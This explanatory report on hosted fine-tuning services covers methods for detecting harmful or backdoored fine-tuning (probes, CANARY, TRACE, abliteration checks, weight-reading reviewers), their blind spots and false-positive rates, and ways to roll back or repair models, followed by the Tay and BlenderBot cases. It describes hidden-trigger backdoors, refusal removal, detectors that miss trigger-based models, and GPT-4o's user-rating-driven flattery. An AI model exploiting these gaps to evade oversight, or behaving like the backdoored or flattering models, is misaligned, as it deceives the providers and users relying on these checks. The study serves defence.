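| Fine-tuned model judging the request itself | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% for each | 0% to 0.2% |

The probe averaged over 99% across the seven codes. It did much worse on codes when the researchers trained it only on plain text, but improved a lot when they added a single family of codes to its training. A provider would therefore need examples of roughly the right kind of attack before relying on a probe.

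Because the coded test requests were all harmful, a check could have passed this part of the benchmark by recognising coded text, without recognising harm. A provider might be satisfied with that, since innocent customers rarely write in secret codes, but the result is little evidence of how the check would handle harmful requests made in ordinary language to a model trained for fraud.

The probe judged at least 99.6% of requests correctly on the models with harmless fine-tuning. An error rate of 0.4% would mean 40 mistakes in every 10,000 requests, which a busy customer might send in a day. The probe's detection rates on CIFR are not comparable with the auditing agent's, because the probe judges requests once the model is in use, while the agent judges the fine-tuning job beforehand.

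Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against customers who know about it and adapt to it, or against attacks that do not involve codes. They found that information about harm is spread widely through the activations. After removing the direction the first probe had used, they could train another that worked just as well, and could repeat this about 100 times. A single probe may therefore miss some signs of harm that another would find.

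### Comparing activations before and after training

A provider can also run the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model and compare their activations. In June 2026, Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposed a check of this kind that needs no examples of harmful requests. It uses 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the customer's field and calculates, for each prompt x,

score(x) = ‖F(h_tuned(x) − h_original(x))‖²

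The two h terms are the two models' activations at the last token, and F is a filter that removes features that mostly reflect style and formatting. To separate activations into features, the filter uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. The score is the squared length of what remains, and the check flags a model whose average score is well above that of models fine-tuned for harmless purposes.

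Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with only half a billion weights. Parekh trained it on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. CANARY reached an AUROC of 1.000 at every share, while a method that checked the model's answers for harm detected none when the share was below 7.5%. CANARY did not flag training on a harmless legal persona or on random text, so its score does not respond to every kind of change.

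One of the four models in the study, with 1.7 billion weights, had an AUROC of only about 0.82 when 5% of the data was harmful. When Parekh trained the half-billion-weight model through a small adapter instead of changing all its weights, the AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. This is a serious weakness for hosted services because they commonly train adapters.

Parekh reports a false positive rate below 2.5%, but derives this figure from the threshold's position on an assumed bell curve, not from counting false alarms among many innocent models. The gap in scores between harmful and innocent models hardly grew as the share of harmful data rose from 1% to 20%, so a provider could not use the score to estimate how much of a file was harmful. Parekh tested only models with at most 2 billion weights, and all the harmful data was medical advice.

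CANARY did poorly in an independent test on larger models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, 2026) found no official code, so they rebuilt CANARY from its description and tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. With 1% harmful data, its AUROC was 0.548, barely better than guessing. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, and Bao and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own. They also used adapters, where Parekh had already found CANARY weaker. Even so, CANARY's perfect score on a tiny model is a poor guide to how it would work in a commercial service.

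### Reading the change in the weights

The method that Bao and colleagues proposed, TRACE, does not run the model at all. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and compares the difference with reference models that the auditor has trained in advance. Some references learned only to answer harmful requests. The others learned either to refuse those requests or to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. Averaging the weight changes within each group gives a typical harmful change and a typical innocent one. TRACE then finds the numbers a and b, neither below zero, that come closest to satisfying

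weight change = a × harmful reference + b × innocent reference

and calculates

score = a / (a + b)

The score is close to 1 if the customer's training moved the weights mostly in the harmful direction, and close to 0 if it moved them mostly in the innocent one. Four to eight references of each kind worked nearly as well as 16. The table gives the AUROC for telling harmful jobs from innocent ones, averaged over the four models.

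| Harmful share of the training data | TRACE | CANARY as rebuilt by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.548 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.573 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.650 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.735 |

Each training file had 100 examples, so the 1% row reflects a single harmful example. TRACE could also distinguish harmful answers from refusals. The researchers trained pairs of models on identical requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals, and the AUROC was 0.998 when these examples made up 5% of the training data. A check that makes this distinction would benefit customers who build moderation tools or add refusals to keep a model safe.

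TRACE kept working when Bao and colleagues changed the learning rate, the length of training and the source of the harmful data. It also ranked models correctly by their share of harmful data when the files had 10,000 varied examples, though they tried this on only two models. Jailbreaks tended to succeed more often on models with higher TRACE scores.

TRACE failed on a kind of harm that its reference models did not cover. For models that turned toxic only when a request contained a trigger, the AUROC was 0.232, meaning TRACE usually rated them safer than benign models. Adding 24 reference models with the same kind of trigger raised the AUROC to 0.721. Bao and colleagues did not test reinforcement fine-tuning. In the tests with little harmful data, they had only ten benign models for each original model, far too few to measure a 1% false positive rate.

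A related check looks for models whose owners have edited out the tendency to refuse. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) examined 57 published models of this kind and 37 public models with innocent changes. The check measures how far a model's activations still separate harmful from harmless requests, compared with the original model. It combines this with a measure of how much of the weight change lies along a single direction, which is typical of this kind of edit.

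The combined AUROC was 0.95. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the check caught 90% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them automatically. The check also requires a trustworthy copy of the original model. A hosted fine-tuning service has one, but a website that shares models may have to rely on uploaders to say which model they started from.

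### Unrequested behaviour

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can make it do something its owner never wanted, even if it still refuses every request it refused before. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert particular content into one type of task. For instance, a writing assistant might mention the same place in every short poem.

Sun and colleagues' check for tampering needs only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. It compares the models' next-token probabilities across 141 types of task and selects the three types where they differ most. Both models then answer prompts of those types, and the check looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's. On 216 tampered models from two families, detection improved as the tampering became more effective,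 and there were few false alarms on clean models. A provider could use the same idea to spot a model that keeps steering people towards one fake investment firm. The experiments tested planted content, so the results do not apply to fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) added a short description of what the training was meant to change. A script turned the weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affected most. An AI reviewer read this list alongside the description and looked for anything security-relevant that the description did not cover. The tampered models wrote code that sent data to the wrong web address whenever a request contained a trigger.

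The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 tampered models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the new address was described as intended, it flagged only one of the 47. In a similar check, the phishing-drill firm could describe what its training is for, and the reviewer could treat convincing bank emails as expected and anything else as suspicious, but a gang could give the same description.

Bulut used a very small model, with 270 million weights, and could not show that the AI reviewer did better than a simple set of rules. The reviewer caught none of 48 tampered adapters when it read the weights, but caught 41 when it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs.

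### False positive rates outside the laboratory

Bulut measured that 2.2% false positive rate on 320 clean models, which makes it one of the better-supported figures here, though the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%. All the clean models were versions of one original model, trained on the same sort of task with the same settings. Customers of a hosted service, by contrast, have many kinds of data and can often choose settings such as the learning rate.

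*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a check for hidden triggers that produced no false alarms with one set of training settings. When the researchers trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored 5% to 6% above the threshold. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed these false alarms, but that comparison included only six clean models. A check that produces few false alarms in a study could therefore still flag harmless customers who train at a lower learning rate.

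A provider could properly measure a check's false positive rate by running the check on thousands of past fine-tuning jobs without acting on the results. Staff would have to review the flagged jobs, since some might be harmful, but the sample would include the provider's real customers and settings.

### False alarms when harmful jobs are rare

As the earlier example of 10,000 jobs showed, most flags can be mistakes even at a false positive rate of 1%. Let p be the share of jobs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

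share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 jobs are again harmful, and that the auditing agent matches its best result, detecting 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. It would catch about six of the harmful jobs and flag about 100 of the 9,990 innocent ones. About 5% of its flags would be correct, so a provider that refused every flagged job would turn away about 18 innocent customers for each harmful one.

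A better detection rate would not do much to raise the share of flags that are correct. If the agent caught all ten harmful jobs, 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 36% at the present detection rate. But to be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a provider would need to test the agent on about 3,000 innocent jobs without a false alarm, and the agent's test had only 100 audits of five models.

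If 500 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful, about three quarters of the agent's flags would be correct. If harmful jobs are more common in some groups, such as jobs from new accounts, a provider could therefore audit those groups most strictly.

The provider could instead have people review the flagged jobs before it acts. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers confirm 90% of the harmful jobs they see and clear 95% of the innocent ones.

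| Procedure | Jobs for people to review | Harmful jobs stopped (of 10) | Innocent jobs stopped (of 9,990) | Share of stopped jobs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone, 1% false positives | 0 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Agent at 1%, then review | 106 | 5.1 | 5 | 50% |
| Agent alone, 5% false positives | 0 | 6.0 | 500 | 1% |
| Agent at 5%, then review | 506 | 5.4 | 25 | 18% |

With a review, the provider would stop about five innocent jobs instead of 100 and let through only half a harmful job more on average. People would read 106 files instead of 10,000. Loosening the agent's threshold and relying on reviewers to correct its mistakes would not be worthwhile here. Reviewers would have 400 more jobs to check, and the provider would stop only about a third of a harmful job more on average, because the agent's detection rate barely rises as its false positive rate goes from 1% to 5%.

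Reviewers can't catch the four harmful jobs that the agent missed. Those customers would get their models, and the provider would have to detect misuse by monitoring how the models are used. A customer who can open new accounts may also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, about two thirds of attackers would get a model through within two attempts.

The second stage also has to make different mistakes from the first. If the agent audited every flagged job again, its errors are unlikely to be independent of those in the first audit. It gave the protein model high scores on average, so a second audit would often repeat that mistake. Even if the errors were independent, the second audit would reduce the 100 false alarms to one but stop only about three harmful jobs. A human reviewer can use information that is not in the file or the weights, for example by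 asking the phishing-drill firm for its contract and calling the bank to confirm it.

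## Methods for returning a model to an earlier state, and tests of them

When a provider learns that a customer's training has done damage, it has to decide how much of that training to undo. Some methods restore the earlier model exactly, but they require files that the provider saved beforehand. Others only make the changed model behave more like the earlier one.

| Method | What the provider needs | Main cost |
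|---|---|---|
| Removing an adapter | The original weights and a record of which adapter belongs to which job | Everything the customer's model learned |
| Clearing instructions and memory | A complete list of the stored text that reaches the model | The user's useful settings and memories |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | A copy of the model from before the bad data | Every later improvement |
| Retraining without the bad data | A clean checkpoint, the remaining data and a record of which examples entered when | Computing time, often close to that of the original training |
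| Unlearning | The bad data, or examples like it | No guarantee that the data's influence is gone |
| Repair | Safety examples, or the original model for comparison | Possible loss of skill, and no guarantee |

### Removing what the customer added

Removing an adapter restores the original weights exactly and takes almost no computation. The provider looks up the customer's model, blocks requests to it and sends any remaining traffic to the original model.

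Some services add the adapter's update to the weights to make the model run faster. Subtracting the update later can leave small rounding errors, because computers store weights with limited precision, so reloading the original file is safer. If fine-tuning changed all the weights, the provider deletes the customer's copy and reloads the original.

The provider also has to look for models derived from the first one. The customer may have trained a second model on top of the first, or trained another model on the first one's answers. Either can keep the harmful skill after the first adapter is gone.

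Clearing steering restores the earlier state just as exactly, provided that the user removes all the steering text. The user has to delete the standing instructions, saved memories and uploaded files, disconnect any linked apps, and start a new conversation, since the old one still contains its earlier messages. Anyone checking the result can ask the cleared account and a new account the same questions, several times each because answers vary by chance.

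Clearing stored text doesn't stop a reseller like Kriminal, which resends its instructions with every request. The provider would have to block those instructions or close the account.

### Rollback of a shared model

When a shared model has been trained on users' conversations and ratings, there is usually no separate adapter to remove. The provider has to work out when the bad data first entered training, then test and redeploy the last checkpoint from before that date. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in this way in 2025.

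Storing the checkpoints is affordable. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 350 gigabytes of weights, saving a copy every day for a month would take about 10.5 terabytes. Checkpoints that allow training to resume are larger because they also hold the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine the size of each update.

The greater drawback of a rollback is that it discards every improvement made since the checkpoint, even those unrelated to the bad data. It can also bring back faults that a later version had fixed. If the provider misjudges when the bad data entered and chooses a checkpoint from after that point, the restored model will still have been trained on some of it.

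### Retraining without the bad data

A provider that wants to keep the later improvements can go back to a clean checkpoint and repeat the training without the bad examples, which researchers call exact unlearning. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) considers this impractical for large models, and notes that training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 took about 1.7 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). That figure is for training from scratch. If a customer's data entered at a later stage, the provider only has to repeat the training from that point on.

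In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that removes training examples from a model so precisely that every number in the result matches a model trained without them. During the original training, the system logs 32 bytes for each small batch of examples, including the random seed and the learning rate, and separately lists which examples were in the batch. To remove examples, it loads the last checkpoint saved before any of them were used and replays the training from the log. The removed examples keep their places in the sequence but have no effect on the weights.

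The system worked on three models. In the largest, with 2.8 billion weights, all the weights and the optimiser's state matched those of a separate run that also ignored the unwanted examples. The log and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

The records are cheap, but the replay often isn't. Removing a random 5% of the examples from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original training. If m bad examples are scattered at random through a training run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and only the first stretch is clean. On average, the share of the run that the provider has to repeat is therefore about

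m / (m + 1)

Removing a single bad example means repeating half the training run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. The share is smaller if the bad examples came late. For the smallest model, removing 203 examples from the middle of the run required repeating 80% of it, while removing 203 from near the end required repeating 41%. A provider could therefore train on data from new or unverified customers last.

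The method can't help with a model whose developer didn't keep such a log. X also tested it only on single processors with fixed software, whereas large models train on thousands of processors at once. But a provider that only wants to remove a harmful influence doesn't need to reproduce the weights exactly. It could retrain on the remaining data in a new order, which would give slightly different weights that are also free of the bad examples' influence. To do this, it would still have to know which examples came from which customer.

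Retraining takes less compute if the provider has planned for it. *Unlearning at Scale* describes an earlier method, SISA, which divides the data among several models and combines their answers, so that only the models trained on the bad data need retraining. A newer system applies a similar idea to adapters, keeping different data in different parts.

### Unlearning as a shortcut

Approximate unlearning tries to get a similar result by training the existing model a little more. A simple version minimises

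loss on data to keep − λ × loss on data to forget

The minus sign makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted examples, while the first term is meant to preserve its other behavior. The number λ sets the balance between these two goals. The provider needs the unwanted examples, or good substitutes, so deleting a customer's file too early can rule this method out.

Raising the loss on some examples can destabilise a model, and later methods try to limit this. A more basic problem is that a model can appear to have forgotten something it still retains. X reviews one study that found unlearned text could still leak private information, and another that found apparently forgotten behaviour sometimes returned quickly.

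Some researchers want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular data, and to use other words for teaching a model to refuse. A model that refuses to write scam emails may satisfy a bank whose customers received them, but someone whose private letters were in the training data has reason to want more than a refusal. Nobody can prove from the finished weights that a model never trained on something, so a provider that has to demonstrate deletion must rely on records of what it did.

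### Repair with a handful of safety examples

Fine-tuning can accidentally remove a model's safeguards. Repair aims to restore them while keeping the skill the model gained from fine-tuning, which an honest customer will still want.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that accidental damage can be very easy to reverse. They gave some versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) extra safety training until those versions answered none of 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset then raised the harmful-response rate of these versions to between 60% and 86%.

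Further training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The refusals may have come back so easily because the fine-tuning had not erased them. Guo and colleagues read the model's activations layer by layer and found that the signal for refusing still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but a stronger signal for complying overtook it. When they replaced the final layer's activations with those of the undamaged model, they restored 97% of its original lean towards refusal. Starting each answer with an apology, which requires no change to the weights, reduced one Llama version's rate from 85.7% to 34.9% and another's from 59.6% to 2.1%.

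*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that, in several model families, responses to harmful content before and after fine-tuning had correlations above 0.77. The models' behaviour on other material changed much more.

Repair did not restore other abilities that the fine-tuning had destroyed. The table shows results for the versions with the most safety training, after training on 5,000 harmless examples and then 50 safety examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts.

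| Model and training | MMLU: before, after fine-tuning, after repair | BoolQ: before, after fine-tuning, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 63.1, 27.6, 28.1 | 84.7, 66.5, 55.8 |
| Llama, adapter | 63.1, 63.2, 63.6 | 84.7, 85.2, 85.2 |
| Qwen, all weights | 73.7, 48.5, 50.7 | 85.6, 78.6, 65.5 |
| Qwen, adapter | 73.7, 70.5, 71.4 | 85.6, 86.9, 86.3 |

After full fine-tuning, the Llama model did little better than guessing on MMLU, and it did no better after the repair. The repair also lowered the BoolQ scores of both fully fine-tuned models by another 11 to 13 points. The adapter versions' scores hardly changed, which is reassuring for hosted services that use adapters. But these tests measure general ability, and Guo and colleagues did not report how well the repaired models did the task in the customer's data.

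### Repair by editing the weights

A provider can also restore refusals without any training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step method called SPECTRA.

First, it finds the original model's refusal direction, r, by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. It then runs harmful requests through the fine-tuned model to find the directions in which one layer responds most strongly. Finally, it edits that layer's weights so that

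new output = old output + α × (r · h) × r

where h is the part of the old output that lies along those strongly responding directions, and α sets the strength. A harmful request should make r · h large and push the model towards refusing. For a harmless request it should be close to zero, so the answer hardly changes.

Chhabra and colleagues tested five models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the edit.

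| Model | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests in the model's own field | Requests with an automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

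Four of the five models already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so most of the benefit was on harder tests. The Llama finance model's gain in its own field was two requests out of 142. The Gemma finance model, which had lost the most, improved greatly on most tests, although another jailbreak's success rate against it rose from 8% to 10%.

The models mostly kept their performance on the customers' tasks. Neither medical model's scores changed on two medical tests, and scores on the legal and financial tests rose or fell by at most 3.3 points. The Gemma finance model's improvement came with a five-point drop on BoolQ and a 1.3-point rise in refusals of harmless requests. An older method that pushes every answer towards refusal raised those refusals by about 90 points, which would make a model useless.

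The method may work less well in long conversations. On a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions, the Gemma finance model's score fell from 29% to 13%, though the Gemma medical model's rose from 10% to 24%. Chhabra and colleagues caution that all the scores on this test were low. They also note that their method needs different settings for each model, so a provider with thousands of customers would have to find those settings automatically or reuse them.

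### Repair by targeted further training

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training signal is weaker for later tokens, so the model's choice of those tokens stays closer to what it was before safety training.

Their method compares a safety-trained model with the version from before that training. At each point in a harmful answer, it picks out the 100 tokens that the earlier version favours most relative to the safety-trained one. Training then minimises

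loss = teacher loss + α × penalty on those tokens

The teacher loss keeps the model close to a "teacher" whose token scores are 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the earlier version. The teacher therefore amplifies the changes made by safety training. The penalty lowers the scores of the tokens the method picked out.

The researchers first damaged three models by training adapters on the harmless Dolly dataset, and then applied the repair.

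| Model | Harmful-response rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 1.4% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.0% | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.3% |

The repaired models seem to have kept most of what they learned. For Llama 3.1, fine-tuning had reduced the loss on the evaluation data from 1.9 to 1.2, and the repair raised it only to 1.3. Its score on school mathematics rose from 72.4 to 78.1, higher than before the fine-tuning. But the repair used training problems from the same collection as the test, so this rise is poor evidence that the repair preserves skills it doesn't train.

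In a harder test, the researchers started the model's answer with harmful text and let it continue. The repaired model produced harmful answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model before any fine-tuning. On this test, the repair undid the damage from the customer's fine-tuning but did not fix the weakness already present in the original model.

All of these methods add a step before a model goes into service. *Q-realign* (2026) tries to avoid the extra step by repairing the model during quantisation, in which providers store the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Many providers already quantise their models, so they could make the repair without more training.

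### Repair after deliberate harm

The three main repair studies all dealt with accidental safety loss. Their results don't show that repair works after harmful fine-tuning, because training a model directly not to refuse may change it differently, and a hostile customer may have planned for a repair.

Experiments with deliberately harmful data have given conflicting results. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful examples, and the models then answered more than 95% of harmful requests. Training each model on a single well-chosen refusal reduced the rate to 0% for Llama 3.1, 16.4% for Mistral and 10.0% for Qwen 2.5, all lower than before the harmful training. The rate depended on which refusal they used. In tests on Llama 2, it was 0% after training on a general refusal about security, but 16.4% after training on one about malware.

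In another test, the harmful behaviour depended on a hidden trigger. The repair example did not contain the trigger, yet the harmful-response rate with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0% in the Llama model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what to test because they had planted the trigger themselves, and a provider usually wouldn't know what to test.

Zhang, He and colleagues concluded that one example is enough to repair the model, however much harmful data the customer used. Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested the one-example repair in *TRACE*, using three harmful datasets with Llama 3.1 and a newer Qwen model, and got much worse results in most tests. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful requests.

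| Harmful training data | Llama 3.1: before and after one-example repair | Qwen 3.5: before and after one-example repair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples | 82% → 0% | 97% → 64% |
| 500 examples | 90% → 33% | 95% → 47% |
| 1,000 examples | 89% → 87% | 98% → 98% |

The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so the number of examples may not explain the different results. Li, He and colleagues also compared the one-example repair with their own method. Even so, a provider can't assume that one safety example will be enough for every job.

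Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to Bao and colleagues' detection method of the same name. The provider fine-tunes its own model on harmful data and ordinary tasks in small steps. At each step, it trains an adapter to restore the damaged model's refusals without hurting its performance on the ordinary tasks. The provider does this once and can then attach the finished adapter to any customer's version of the same model in about half a second.

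The adapter reduced unsafe answers to 0% in all six cases in the table. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into useful training data, at most 6% of answers were unsafe after the repair, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points. Another method, SafeDelta, was about as safe on the mixed data but cut one Llama model's mathematics score from 40% to 2%, a loss that a provider testing only for refusals would have missed.

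Li, He and colleagues assume that customers never receive the weights, and they did not test the repair against customers who know about it and train against it. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed models' safeguards with several kinds of fine-tuning and then tried several kinds of repair. The repairs often worked only partly, and the most effective one lowered Llama 3.1's general ability. Some repairs made a model less safe if it had resisted the harmful training. When the researchers damaged and repaired the same model five times, each repair tended to leave it a little less safe than the one before.

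Repair also shares a weakness with some constraints on training. It can restore refusals of openly harmful requests but still leave a fraudster with a model that writes convincing fake bank emails. If a provider believes a fine-tuning job was deliberately harmful, removing the adapter takes less work than repair and is more certain to succeed.

### Looking for behaviour that survives a repair

A repaired model that refuses every request in a standard test may still misbehave in circumstances the test doesn't cover. The best place to look for those circumstances is the training file. The provider can repeat the test using the file's standing instructions, formats, topics and any codes, and compare the repaired model with the original. Dubiński and colleagues used this method to find misbehaviour that almost never appeared in response to ordinary questions.

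Researchers could run a blind trial to find out how well a repair method works in general. One team would train many models, giving some a hidden behaviour that is set off by a trigger and leaving the others clean. A second team would repair and test all the models without knowing which were which. The first team would then use the real triggers to check which hidden behaviours had survived, and use the results from the clean models to measure how often the testers raise false alarms.

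Another test is to train the repaired model and the original a little further on the same data. If harmful behaviour appears sooner in the repaired model than in the original, the repair probably suppressed it without removing it. The provider can also examine the model's internals, for example by checking whether the weights still differ from the original's in a direction typical of harmful training. Guo and colleagues showed that a refusal signal can survive inside a model without showing in its answers, and a harmful tendency might survive a repair in the same way.

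None of these tests can rule out a hidden behaviour. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen requests, its true harmful-response rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. This does not rule out harmful answers to requests that contain a trigger nobody tried. The provider avoids this uncertainty if it returns to weights that were never trained on the customer's data.

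### A harmful job discovered after 20 days

Suppose a customer trains an adapter on fake bank emails on day 10 and from then on sends 500 emails written by the model every day. The customer has agreed to share data with the provider, and on day 20 the provider includes 50 of the customer's training examples in an update to its shared model. On day 30, a bank traces the emails to the customer's account.

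The provider should first copy the adapter, the training file and the usage records to a secure place, because investigators may need them. It can then block the customer's model within minutes and look for other models the customer trained from it or on its answers.

The shared model is harder to deal with. Returning to the checkpoint from day 19 would remove the 50 examples, but also every improvement the provider has made since. If the examples were scattered through the day-20 update, retraining without them would require repeating about 98% of that update on average, plus all the training that followed. The provider might instead test whether 50 examples had any noticeable effect on such a large model, and try unlearning or repair if they did.

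| Consequence by day 30 | What the provider can do about it |
|---|---|
| The customer's model on the provider's servers | Remove it completely |
| Other models that the customer trained from it | Remove those it can find on its own servers |
| The 50 examples in the shared model | Remove them by rollback or retraining |
| About 10,000 emails already sent | Nothing to recall them, but it can help the bank warn the recipients |
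| Money and passwords that victims gave away | Pass on evidence quickly, so that banks can try to stop payments and victims can change their passwords |
| Emails that the customer saved | Nothing, and the customer can reuse them or train another model on them |
| Weights that the customer downloaded | Nothing technical, because the customer can run and copy them elsewhere |

The last row applies only if the service lets customers download what they train, as Tinker does for some models. In that case, removing the adapter from the provider's servers would do little to stop the fraudster, who could keep using a downloaded copy.

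If the bank's report had come on day 12, the customer would have sent about 1,000 emails instead of 10,000, and the examples would not yet have reached the shared model. If the report had come on day 45 and the provider kept usage records for only 30 days, the provider would have already lost the records from the first five days of the fraud, which it needed to identify some of the earliest victims.

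## Case histories of shared assistants changed by user input

A change to a shared assistant reaches everyone who uses it, unlike a change to a customer's private copy. Companies have twice publicly withdrawn a shared assistant, or an update to one, because of user input. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after people deliberately abused it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after ordinary users' ratings had helped make the model flatter people. Between these events, Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 and studied how a chatbot could learn from the public without learning from trolls.

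### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Within hours, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and anti-Semitic language. O'Reilly's book chapter *Chatbots Breaking Bad* reports that these users exploited a feature that made Tay repeat what they told it. Microsoft also blamed a coordinated effort by some users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* adds that Tay at first parroted people and later wrote offensive posts of its own.

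Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, so many of the worst posts may have involved no change to the model. The posts Tay composed itself could mean that it had learned from the abuse, or just that it was replying to hostile messages. Microsoft took responsibility for failing to foresee the problem, but Lee noted in *Tay*, a report for the BBC, that the company did not explain exactly what the vulnerability was. The case is good evidence that organised users can make a public chatbot misbehave within hours, but much weaker evidence that they can do so by changing its weights.

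Anyone on Twitter could see Tay's faulty replies. Microsoft took the whole service offline within 24 hours and did not replace it with an earlier version. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On March 30, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

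### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept a memory of its conversations. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs up or down, and Meta planned to use the conversations and ratings to improve later versions.

*Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that within days the chatbot was repeating anti-Semitic stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Fortune (2022) compared the chatbot to Tay.

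But users had not taught BlenderBot 3 to say these things. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) explains that Meta trains the model in large batches and does not update it during conversations. In the first days, its weights contained nothing from the public demo. The offensive replies must have come from its earlier training, web pages it found, or what users had typed and the chatbot had remembered.

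Meta kept the demo running and had no bad update to reverse. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that the company had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 messages, and users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. If that percentage refers to the 260,000 messages, users flagged about 290 replies, which is more than enough to attract news coverage.

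### Learning from users who include trolls

Meta still had to decide which users to learn from. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to do this on a small task, training a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from simulated users. Half of these users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls.

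The filters first split the data into several parts. For each part, a model trained on the others predicts the labels, and the filter compares these predictions with the users' labels. The filter can then drop the labels that disagree, drop everything from users whose labels disagree too often, or do both. The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong.

| Training method | Helpers only | Half trolls, who reverse 80% of their labels | Half trolls, who send only unsafe messages and mark them safe |
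|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Drop all troll examples, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The filter that considered each user's whole record as well as the single example worked best against trolls who reversed labels. But only 54% of what it removed was troll material, so it also discarded many honest examples. Against trolls who passed off unsafe messages as safe, all three filters did worse than no filter. A provider that chooses its filter by testing it against one kind of troll could therefore make things worse when it faces another kind.

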